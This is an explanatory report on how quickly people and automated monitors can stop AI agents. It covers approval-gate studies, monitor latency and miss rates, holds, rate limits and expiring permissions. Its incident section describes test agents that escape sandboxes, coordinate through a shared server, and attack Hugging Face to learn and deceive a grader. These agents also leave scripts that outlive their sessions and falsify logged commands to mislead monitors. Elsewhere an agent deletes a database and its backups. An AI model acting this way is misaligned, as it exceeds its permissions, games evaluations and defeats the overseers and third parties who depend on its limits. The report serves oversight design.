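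People who missed an error were usually confident in the code, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Advanced programmers caught 57 percent of the silent errors and beginners caught 17 percent, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

People also pay less attention when a system works well. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a long line of research in which people monitored reliable automation less closely and became less able to step in when it failed. In their interviews with 12 regular AI users, one described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another said that discovering an invented citation "snapped me out of it".

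In the experiment, a visible failure may have made people more alert only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. It is also well below the 39 percent caught before people had seen any visible failure, so a return to normal attention can't be the whole explanation. The tasks lasted minutes, so the experiment doesn't test how attention holds up over a whole shift, when there may be nothing to find.

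### Approving without checking

An approval gate removes the time pressure because the action waits for the person, but it still depends on that person's judgement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

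| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when shown |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18 | 40% |
| An AI reviewer, which referred doubtful actions to the person | 10 | 46% |
| Rules the person had set in advance | 10.9 on average | 67% |

In the first group, people spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds per decision. Some of the actions they let through were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 percent allowed. But 35 percent let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

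The AI reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the person. People in that group had fewer requests and spent about 12 seconds on each, but they still approved almost half of these actions. In the third group, most people set their rules to "ask", which put off the decision until the request appeared. No real money or messages were at stake, so people might be more careful with their own accounts. However, participants handled requests for only a few minutes, while people who work with agents may face them all day.

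In everyday use, people accept 93 percent of Claude Code's approval requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, provides more direct evidence. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

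Developers who reviewed code closely were not reliably more careful about approving agents' actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. Doing so was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70 percent) than among those who reported none (43 percent). This difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both their awareness of problems and how quickly they approved actions.

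*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make the consequences clear. Such requests can be hard to judge even for someone who reads them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

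Software can make the problem worse if it treats past approvals as permission for future actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues advise against this in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115.

### Interrupting an agent at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in late 2025 and early 2026, people approved fewer of Claude Code's actions one by one and interrupted it more often as they gained experience with it.

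| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with all actions approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns interrupted by the user | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people let the agent work and step in when necessary. The survey by Wu and colleagues fits that interpretation, since 57 percent of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

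Anthropic counted interruptions but did not report how long people took to react to a problem, or whether the action they wanted to prevent had already happened, so frequent interruptions don't show that people interrupt in time. Many interruptions had nothing to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing information or corrections, and another 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey, 65 percent of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34 percent when it was about to run a risky command.

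Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which a person can easily watch. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. An overseer of such a run is watching for a rare event, since only about 0.8 percent of the actions Anthropic sampled from its wider business appeared irreversible. People were also less involved in complex tasks, where 67 percent of tool calls had some form of human involvement, compared with 87 percent on the simplest tasks.

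Data from the software analytics company Jellyfish also support this. Jellyfish's *AI Agent Autonomy* classifies supervision as low when a person is active for at most 30 percent of a turn. Supervision was low in 9 percent of ordinary turns and 83 percent of the longest ones. Part of the difference comes from how a turn is defined. A turn ends when the person types something, so a long turn necessarily includes little typing.

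The agent can also stop itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Such a pause gives the person time to think even if they haven't noticed a problem, but it helps only if the agent recognises that it is unsure.

Public reports of failures suggest that late intervention is a larger part of the problem when agents are more autonomous. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 incidents. In 60, people could see that something was wrong but had no real opportunity to prevent it, and 54 of these involved highly autonomous agents. Only 38 of the incidents with highly autonomous agents were classified as errors that nobody noticed in time. These counts reflect what reached the news, so they are not failure rates. In one case, an agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine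 seconds, roughly the time Yan's participants spent on a single approval.

### Checks that block and reviews that follow

An automated monitor can run as a *blocking check*, which holds each action until the monitor has assessed it, or as a *delayed review*, which takes place while the agent continues.

Holding an action takes almost no time in itself. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), adding a first monitor to an agent framework took about 0.4 milliseconds, not counting the time the monitor would need to reach a verdict. That time depends mainly on how much the monitor has to write. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a model that writes a single token (a unit of text), either "allow" or "block". The model in *StepGuard* (2026) writes about 196 tokens per check. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) applies fixed rules first and consults a language model only when the rules don't settle the matter.

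| Monitor | Measured delay |
|---|---|
| *Persona Guardrail* | 19 to 25 ms typically; under about 61 ms in nine cases out of ten |
| *Agent-Sentry*, rules only | less than 10 ms for a whole run |
| *StepGuard* | 600 ms per action |
| *Agent-Sentry*, language model | 1.2 s per action |

These systems ran on different hardware and made different kinds of decisions, so the table doesn't rank them. The first row also leaves out network delays, which could easily exceed 20 milliseconds.

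The delays add up over a task but remain small compared with the agent's working time. *StepGuard* checked about four actions per task, which took 2.5 seconds in total, or 7 percent of the task's duration. *Agent-Sentry* consulted its language model for only 3.1 percent of decisions, so its delay averaged 0.07 seconds per run instead of the 2.4 seconds needed to consult the model every time. Computing costs can be a larger obstacle than delay. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring may cost about as much as running the agent.

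A delayed review can examine a longer stretch of work, use a slower model or ask a person, but each of these options adds to the stop latency. The delay can be much longer when people make the final decision. For instance, OpenAI gives its staff up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the activity, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

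### What automated monitors miss

A monitor that fails to recognise a harmful action never orders a stop, just as people in stop-signal experiments sometimes never begin to stop. Claude Code's auto mode shows how hard it is to reduce such misses. It replaces the human approver with a blocking check on actions such as shell commands and web requests. The agent can read files and edit those in its own project unchecked. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict on each checked action. If the filter objects, the model reconsiders the action with written reasoning before blocking it.

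Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 actions from ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look reduced false alarms from 85 to 4 per thousand ordinary actions, but it also let through more of the unwanted ones. The 17 percent is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be 10 or 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to, an error that a faster monitor would still make.

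Running the same monitor repeatedly helps only if its misses are partly random. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic's monitoring examined 40 simulated attacks ten times each. It caught 8 every time, caught 12 only some of the time, and missed 20 every time. More runs could therefore have helped with the 12, but probably not with the 20.

### The chance of a timely stop

A simple model shows how delay and misses combine when an agent keeps working during a review. Let L be the stop latency, m the average time between the first sign of trouble and the commit point, and q the share of harmful actions that the monitor misses. Suppose also that the available time follows an exponential distribution, in which short intervals are common and long ones rare. The share of cases that leave more time than L is then e^(−L/m), and a stop succeeds only if the monitor also recognises the problem:

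chance of a timely stop = (1 − q) × e^(−L/m).

If m is 20 seconds and the monitor misses nothing, a latency of 3 seconds gives e^(−0.15), or 86 percent, and a latency of 30 seconds gives e^(−1.5), or 22 percent. The table also covers miss rates of 17 percent, as in the test of auto mode, and 50 percent, for a much weaker monitor.

| Stop latency | No misses | 17% missed | 50% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
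| 0 s | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| 3 s | 86% | 71% | 43% |
| 8 s | 67% | 56% | 34% |
| 30 s | 22% | 19% | 11% |

A monitor that misses a fraction q of harmful actions has at most a 1 − q chance of stopping one in time, however fast it is. An instant monitor that misses 17 percent does slightly worse than one that misses none but takes 3 seconds, and the two would be equal if the delay were 3.7 seconds. A 50 percent miss rate lowers the chance as much as a 14-second delay.

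The first row also describes a blocking check, however long it takes. The action waits for the verdict, so the delay drops out of the formula and only the misses remain.

How much speed matters depends on m, the average time available. If m is 2 seconds, a stop that takes 3 seconds succeeds in 22 percent of cases. If m is 10 minutes, a person who needs 30 seconds will be in time in 95 percent. A human overseer can therefore be fast enough to stop harm that builds up slowly, but far too late to stop a single command.

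The formula treats latency as fixed, but people's reaction times vary widely. Someone who takes 5 seconds half the time and 55 seconds otherwise averages 30 seconds, but would be in time in 42 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for someone who always takes 30 seconds. Using only the average can therefore understate how often an overseer is in time. The formula also assumes that misses are unrelated to the time available. If a monitor mostly misses actions that happen too soon to stop anyway, its misses prevent fewer stops than the table suggests.

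By the same arithmetic, asking a person to confirm an alarm while the agent continues makes a successful stop much less likely. Suppose a monitor takes 1.6 seconds, misses 17 percent of harmful actions and stops the agent by itself. With m at 20 seconds, it succeeds in 77 percent of cases. If a person must confirm each alarm, takes 12 seconds and wrongly dismisses 46 percent of real alarms, as in Yan's second group, the chance falls to about 23 percent. But the automatic stop also acts on every false alarm, and in a long task someone may have to spend time restarting the agent and checking its unfinished work after each one.

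## How long has stopping taken in real incidents?

In two of the best-documented incidents, people had warning signs long before they stopped the software. In July 2026, OpenAI began to halt a test whose agents were breaking into computer systems. Its staff had first linked a security alert to that test 22 days earlier. In 2012, staff at the trading firm Knight Capital saw unusual trades piling up as soon as the market opened, but they took about 45 minutes to stop them, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

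### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can write working attacks on flawed software. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. Most of the harmful activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

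The agents could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. They used it to leave one another messages and later to get onto the internet. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test, and the search led them to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI published the dates in a technical report in August (times are in UTC):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
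| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents get round the block on internet access; around this time, an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package server |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the test and advise that stopping is not required |
| 4 to 6 July | The agents' activity brings the server down; OpenAI takes it offline, revokes credentials and rebuilds it |
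| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain secrets from Hugging Face's systems |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents spread through Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks the test completely and links its agents to the break-in |
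| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives |

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system that uses language models to pick out real threats from security data. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The connection emerged on 20 July, when credentials OpenAI's agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

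### Detection, judgement and execution

Stop latency in these incidents has three parts. *Detection* lasts until someone who could respond learns of the trouble, *judgement* lasts until someone decides to stop the agent, and *execution* lasts until the agent can no longer act.

| Sign of trouble | Detection | Judgement | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access, 26 May | Around the same time | Nobody ordered a stop | None |
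| Administrator access, 26 June | About a day | Staff advised against a stop | None |
| Server outage, late on 4 July | Less than a day | Less than a day | Server offline on 5 July |
| Renewed internet access, 8 July | 11.5 days | At most 5.6 hours | Test blocked by 20 July; last related model shut down on 29 July |

On 19 July, the agents did further damage before anyone responded to the alert. They read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, almost three hours before responders began to stop the test. OpenAI does not give the time of the decision to stop, so the 5.6 hours from the alert to the start of the response cannot be divided exactly into time spent deciding and time spent acting.

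The alert came just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends, as did most of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI does not blame the timing, but Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Execution continued after responders stopped the test. An administrator account that an agent had created at 16:48 on 19 July remained until 00:55 the next day. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 such accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI shut down another version that was still running with little traffic. Staff may therefore report that everything has stopped when only the activity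 they know about has.

### Which delay cost most

The delay in judgement probably mattered most. Detection took longer, at 11.5 days, and that made it impossible to protect Hugging Face, because the agents needed only about three days to get from the internet to its secrets. But OpenAI did not need a new detection in July. Its staff had seen the messages and the internet access in late May, and on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, they linked the alert to a test whose agents were using the package server as a message board.

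Stopping that one test run on 27 June might not have been enough. OpenAI interrupted the agents on 5 July, fixed the flaws it had found, and let the tests resume two days later. Agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. An earlier stop would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to find out what the agents were doing and why.

Some employees knew part of the answer, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The decision to restart on 7 July was therefore at least as harmful as the decision not to stop on 27 June, and both might have gone differently if the people in charge had known what those employees knew.

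OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have".

Before the break-in, carrying out a shutdown was the smallest problem. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, the same day it decided to. A faster way to stop would have made little difference in June, because nobody wanted to stop then.

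### What the agents were doing

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the agents' side of the incident. The researchers, from the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

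Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, within four hours according to Greenblatt. But they believed the grading program would also check how they had obtained the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked so they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

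The agents organised themselves faster than people could have followed. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 11 July, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent in roughly half a day.

The board also let work continue after an agent had ended. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget. Others left scripts that would report to the board after the agents had finished. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys and code from the earlier attacks and used them to regain administrator access.

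The sharpest drop in activity may have been an accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven that the researchers identified as the main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the agents, but could not identify it. The remaining agents continued the attack without the coordinators, and almost a day later they copied source code from Hugging Face.

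The agents also gave one another stop orders. They wrote HOLD, VETO or STOP on the board to avoid interfering with one another, and often obeyed. One waited for a teammate to respond about a missing file, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected. Another gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Human overseers could face the same problem if an agent took their silence as approval. OpenAI describes another case in which an agent had doubts about running unauthorised code at Hugging Face until a second agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

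In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, agents made the record show a different command from the one that ran, which might have misled an automated monitor that saw only the commands. All the cases the researchers found were small tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have had plenty of evidence, because they wrote openly there about cheating.

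The investigation does not show how well OpenAI responded, because the agreement with the company excluded its safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned remedies. The researchers also relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and they warn that the agents made errors, some of which may not have been caught.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and set time limits for responding, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which review the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system finding something concerning.

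If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The second rule changes what happens when staff are unsure about an alert. In June, they investigated one, found a real cause and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have to pause the test unless the alert was a false alarm. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, so the outcome still depends on how the system ranks what it finds.

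The two limits add up to an hour, not counting the time before the monitor detects anything or the time needed to carry out the pause. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03, so the pause would have been due by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

On 11 July, the same hour would have been too long if the monitor had reacted only to the break-in, because agents obtained Hugging Face's credentials at 04:38 and had posted them on the message board by 05:04, 26 minutes later. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a total of 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of about 160 an hour.

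Other attacks have been faster. ZeroHunt, a security website, describes an intrusion in which an AI agent copied a table of login credentials from a database. This stage took 113 seconds, with the agent using eight connections at once. Earlier in the attack, the agent had waited 48 minutes between obtaining cloud credentials and first using them. Defenders who noticed the theft of the cloud credentials immediately would have had 48 minutes to cancel them, but defenders who noticed only the copying would have had less than two minutes to respond. The timings are second-hand, since ZeroHunt is retelling findings by the security company Sysdig.

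OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if the staff it pages do not respond within a short period, and on tools to halt every test of a given type at once. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Automatic shutdown would prevent trigger failures in which an alert goes unanswered, but it would also act on false alarms.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI requires it for all tests and reinforcement-learning runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and whenever the stronger Astra models use tools. Before the incident, OpenAI had similar monitors on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

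### Would the new monitoring have come in time?

OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have arrived before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, the agents had been on the internet for more than two days and had taken control of the machine that one of the sandboxes ran on. Hundreds of messages about cheating were also on the board. The claim is plausible because the monitors would have had a lot to find.

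The evidence for this claim is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI tested the monitors on the incident after improving their ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in it, so they should do well on it and may do worse on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also does not say how many false alarms the monitors would have raised among the tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and no outsider has checked the claim.

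An alarm would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, but staff decided that the test could continue. If the new monitors had paged staff a day ahead and staff had followed the 30-minute rule, they would have paused the test with more than 23 hours to spare.

Even after a successful pause, overseers must decide when it is safe to resume. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

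### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's software, though not an AI agent, also acted faster than people could understand what it was doing. Knight settled the resulting US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case without admitting or denying most of the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began when a technician missed one of eight servers while installing new trading code. That server still contained a disused function that no longer tracked whether an order had been filled.

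When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began to send orders without stopping. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes.

The first sign had come at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30, when an internal system began sending staff emails that named the faulty function. It sent 97 of them. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that the emails had given Knight a chance to fix the problem before trading began.

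After the market opened, senior staff saw positions growing but could not quickly tell where they were coming from. Their monitoring screen showed no limits, raised no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but none for the system sending the orders.

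Knight's staff tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. The firm had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Staff did not need to know the cause to disconnect it, just as Summer Yue did not need a diagnosis to stop her OpenClaw agent.

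Knight had a warning the year before, in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices. It fixed that system but did not review whether others could also send faulty orders, and the SEC criticised it for preventing only an exact repetition. OpenAI's repairs in early July 2026 similarly closed only the routes its agents had already used, and the agents found another within two days.

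## How can a stop be made to arrive before the action is final?

A stop arrives in time if the overseer is fast enough or if the action waits long enough. For irreversible actions, it is usually better to delay the action, because agents act in seconds and people may need minutes. People in stop-signal experiments similarly slow down when they expect a signal. But a delay also holds up harmless actions, so designers have to choose which actions to hold and for how long.

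### Making the stop faster

Engineers can easily remove some of the delay in stopping an agent because the software causes it. TechTarget, a technology publication, advises sending stop orders to the agent's software immediately instead of having the software check for them at intervals. If it checks every ten seconds, an order waits five seconds on average and ten at most.

An overseer may also order a stop sooner if it can target one part of an agent's work, because halting one session will probably cause less hesitation than halting a whole account. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

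The time a person needs to notice and judge a problem is much harder to reduce. If neither a person nor an automated monitor is fast enough, the remaining option is to move the commit point.

### Holding an action for a fixed time

In a timed hold, the software accepts the agent's action, waits, and carries it out unless someone cancels it. Gmail's cancellation period works this way.

To work out how long the hold should be, assume that the first sign of trouble appears just as the hold begins. This would be the case if the overseer sees the finished email at that moment. Then

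share of noticed bad actions stopped = P(stop latency < hold).

To stop 95 percent of the bad actions that someone notices, the hold must last longer than the 95th percentile of stop latency, the time within which 95 percent of stops take effect.

Suppose a company runs 20 drills and measures these latencies, in seconds: 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 21, 24, 31, 44 and 140.

| Hold | Stops that would have come in time |
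|---|---|
| 10.5 s (the median latency) | 10 of 20 |
| 20 s (about the mean) | 15 of 20 |
| 30 s | 17 of 20 |
| 45 s | 19 of 20 |
| 150 s | 20 of 20 |

If the company held these actions for the average latency, a quarter of them would go through. It needs a 45-second hold to stop 95 percent of them, and a hold more than three times as long to stop them all.

Twenty drills are too few to be sure of the 95th percentile. Even the slowest of 20 stops has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of being faster than the true 95th percentile. With 59 drills, that chance falls below 5 percent. Drills can also mislead because staff expect them. TechTarget recommends running them regularly to measure the response time and to check that the agent has lost its credentials.

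The hold has to be longer if the sign of trouble appears late. If a monitor reads the agent's actions in batches once a minute, an action may wait 60 seconds before the monitor reads it, so the 45-second hold has to become 105 seconds. A hold also doesn't prevent actions that nobody recognises as bad. If the monitor misses 17 percent of bad actions, as in Anthropic's test of Claude Code's auto mode, a hold long enough for 95 percent of stops to arrive in time would prevent 0.83 × 0.95, or 79 percent, of bad actions.

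If a hold releases the action when time runs out, the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. At night, when nobody is watching, such a hold delays the agent without protecting anyone. The software could instead block the action when time runs out, but some useful actions are too urgent to delay. If an agent is freezing a stolen bank card, even 45 seconds may give the thief time to use it.

### What holds cost, and which actions deserve one

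Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, one after another. Holding each for 45 seconds would take 25 hours, so the agent could not finish them in a day. But most actions do not need a hold. In the sample Anthropic examined, about 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the agent would take 16 irreversible actions a day, and holding only those would take 12 minutes.

A hold is worthwhile if

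chance the action is harmful × chance the hold prevents it × damage prevented > cost of the delay.

In a hypothetical case, one action in 10,000 is harmful, each harmful action would cause $10,000 of irreversible damage, and the hold prevents 79 percent of them. The hold then saves an average of 79 cents per action, so a 45-second hold is worthwhile if delay costs less than about $63 an hour.

If someone could repair the same mistake afterwards for $20, the hold would be worthwhile only if an hour of delay cost less than 13 cents. The agent is equally reliable in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the damage can be undone. Holds should therefore depend more on reversibility than on how often the agent makes mistakes.

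The designer must still decide which actions count as irreversible, and may overlook some, such as web requests that leak private data. If the agent can do other work during a hold, it loses less time than estimated, but it may build on an action that the overseer later cancels. For example, it might tell a customer that a refund is on its way while the refund is still on hold.

### Asking for approval

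An approval gate has no such deadline, because the action waits until someone decides, but it takes up the reviewer's time. People in Yan's experiment took about 8 seconds per decision when they reviewed every action. At that rate, reviewing all 2,000 daily actions would take almost four and a half hours, while reviewing only the 16 irreversible ones would take about two minutes.

Fewer requests may also lead to better decisions, since people who see hundreds of them tend to approve them without looking. But a gate makes the agent wait until the reviewer is available. If the agent asks at midnight and the reviewer starts at nine, a two-minute job takes nine hours. The gate also covers only the actions that have to pass through it, which is why Khan put his outside the agent's own software.

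For actions that can't wait until morning, a company can combine the two methods. The software requests approval, and if nobody answers within a set time, it either releases the action or keeps blocking it, whichever does less harm. It might release a message to an existing customer but keep blocking a payment to an unknown account.

### Limiting how much an agent can do before the stop

A *rate limit* caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. It doesn't prevent the first bad action, but it limits how many follow before the stop takes effect:

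actions before the stop ≤ burst allowance + rate × stop latency.

An agent that trashes five emails a second can trash 300 in the minute its owner takes to stop it. With a rate limit of ten a minute and a burst allowance of five, it can trash at most 15. The burst allowance is the number of actions the agent may take at once before the limit begins to slow it down. A spending limit similarly caps how much money the agent can spend before its owner stops it.

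Securities trading in Europe relies heavily on such limits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to block orders that are unusually large or outside a set price range, and to cap the number of messages they send to the market. Firms must also count how often a strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Unlike Knight Capital's $2 million limit, which no software enforced, this shutoff works even if no one notices the problem.

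Limits also block legitimate work, such as a shop's refunds after a product recall. The trading rules allow exceptions, but only for a particular trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk managers have to check the order, and a designated person has to authorise it.

Limiting the number of actions an agent may take doesn't limit the damage, because a single action can do all of it. An agent can delete a database with one command. Limits on each agent can also add up to a large total. About 1,200 agents were active in the Hugging Face incident, and if each of that many agents may spend $500 an hour, they may spend $600,000 an hour in total. Designers therefore need a limit on the size of each action and another on the total for all agents.

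A *circuit breaker* halts the agent when a measurement crosses a threshold. Designers can also set a lower threshold that slows the agent down first.

### Permissions that run out

A permission can expire after a short time unless the overseer's software renews it. The overseer can then stop the agent by not renewing it. If a permission lasts 60 seconds and the software renews it every 20, the agent loses access 40 to 60 seconds after renewals stop, depending on when the last renewal was. One lost renewal message doesn't interrupt the agent's work, because the next arrives before the permission runs out.

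Letting a permission expire is slower than revoking it directly, but it still works if the network drops the stop order or the overseer's computer fails. A careful design uses both methods, so that revocation normally stops the agent within a second and expiry stops it within a minute if revocation fails. TechTarget likewise recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode if it loses contact with the system that controls it.

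The drawback is that a fault in the renewal service stops every agent that depends on it. Expiry also gives no protection if a program renews the permission automatically without checking what the agent is doing, or if the agent has obtained other credentials. During OpenAI's incident, for example, an administrator account that an agent had created for itself lasted about eight hours.

The service that carries out the action has to check whether the permission is still valid. If it checks only when the request arrives, a long job that started one second before the permission expired will run to the end.

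The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, proposed a similar control for hardware in 2024. According to Axios, AI chips would run only with a valid authorisation, which the organisation called an "operating license". Versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Even if it worked perfectly, such a chip would stop only further computation and couldn't recall an email or payment already sent.

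### Deleting in a way that can be undone

Software can make deletion recoverable by moving a file to a trash folder, or marking a database record as deleted, and erasing it only after a set period. This moves the commit point from the moment of deletion to perhaps 30 days later. For deletions, this is better than a 45-second hold because it gives people much more time and doesn't delay the agent.

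The main drawback is the extra storage. If an agent deletes 10 gigabytes a day and the company keeps deleted data for 30 days, it has to store an extra 300 gigabytes. The delay can also cause problems when someone wants data gone, for example because a customer has asked the company to erase personal details or because a file contains a password that many employees can read.

Recoverable deletion fails if the agent can also empty the trash, just as backups didn't help the company whose agent deleted them along with its database. Permanent erasure should require a credential the agent doesn't have, and the agent shouldn't be able to shorten the waiting period.

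Emails and payments have no trash folder once they have left the company, so they still need a hold or an approval gate beforehand.

### How machine builders calculate the distance

Factories have the same timing problem when a person walks towards a moving robot. A sensor detects the person and stops the robot, which has to be at rest before the person can touch it. The standard for this is ISO 13855, whose current, third edition ISO (2024) published in November 2024. It does not set one distance for all machines. Instead, builders calculate the distance between the sensor's detection zone and the hazard:

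S = K × T + D + Z.

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains the terms. K is a person's approach speed, 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a moving hand. T is the total stopping time, from the sensor's response until the machine stops. D (D<sub>DS</sub> in the standard) is how far a person can reach past the sensor before it reacts, and Z covers other uncertainties, such as measurement errors and worn brakes.

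*3D detection zone* (2026), from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, works through an example of an industrial robot with a camera system above it. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and the camera can detect an object 55 millimetres across.

| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Walking while the robot stops (1,600 × 0.3) | 480 mm |
| Forearm and hand reaching in before detection | 388 mm |
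| Uncertainty about the person's position | 50 mm |
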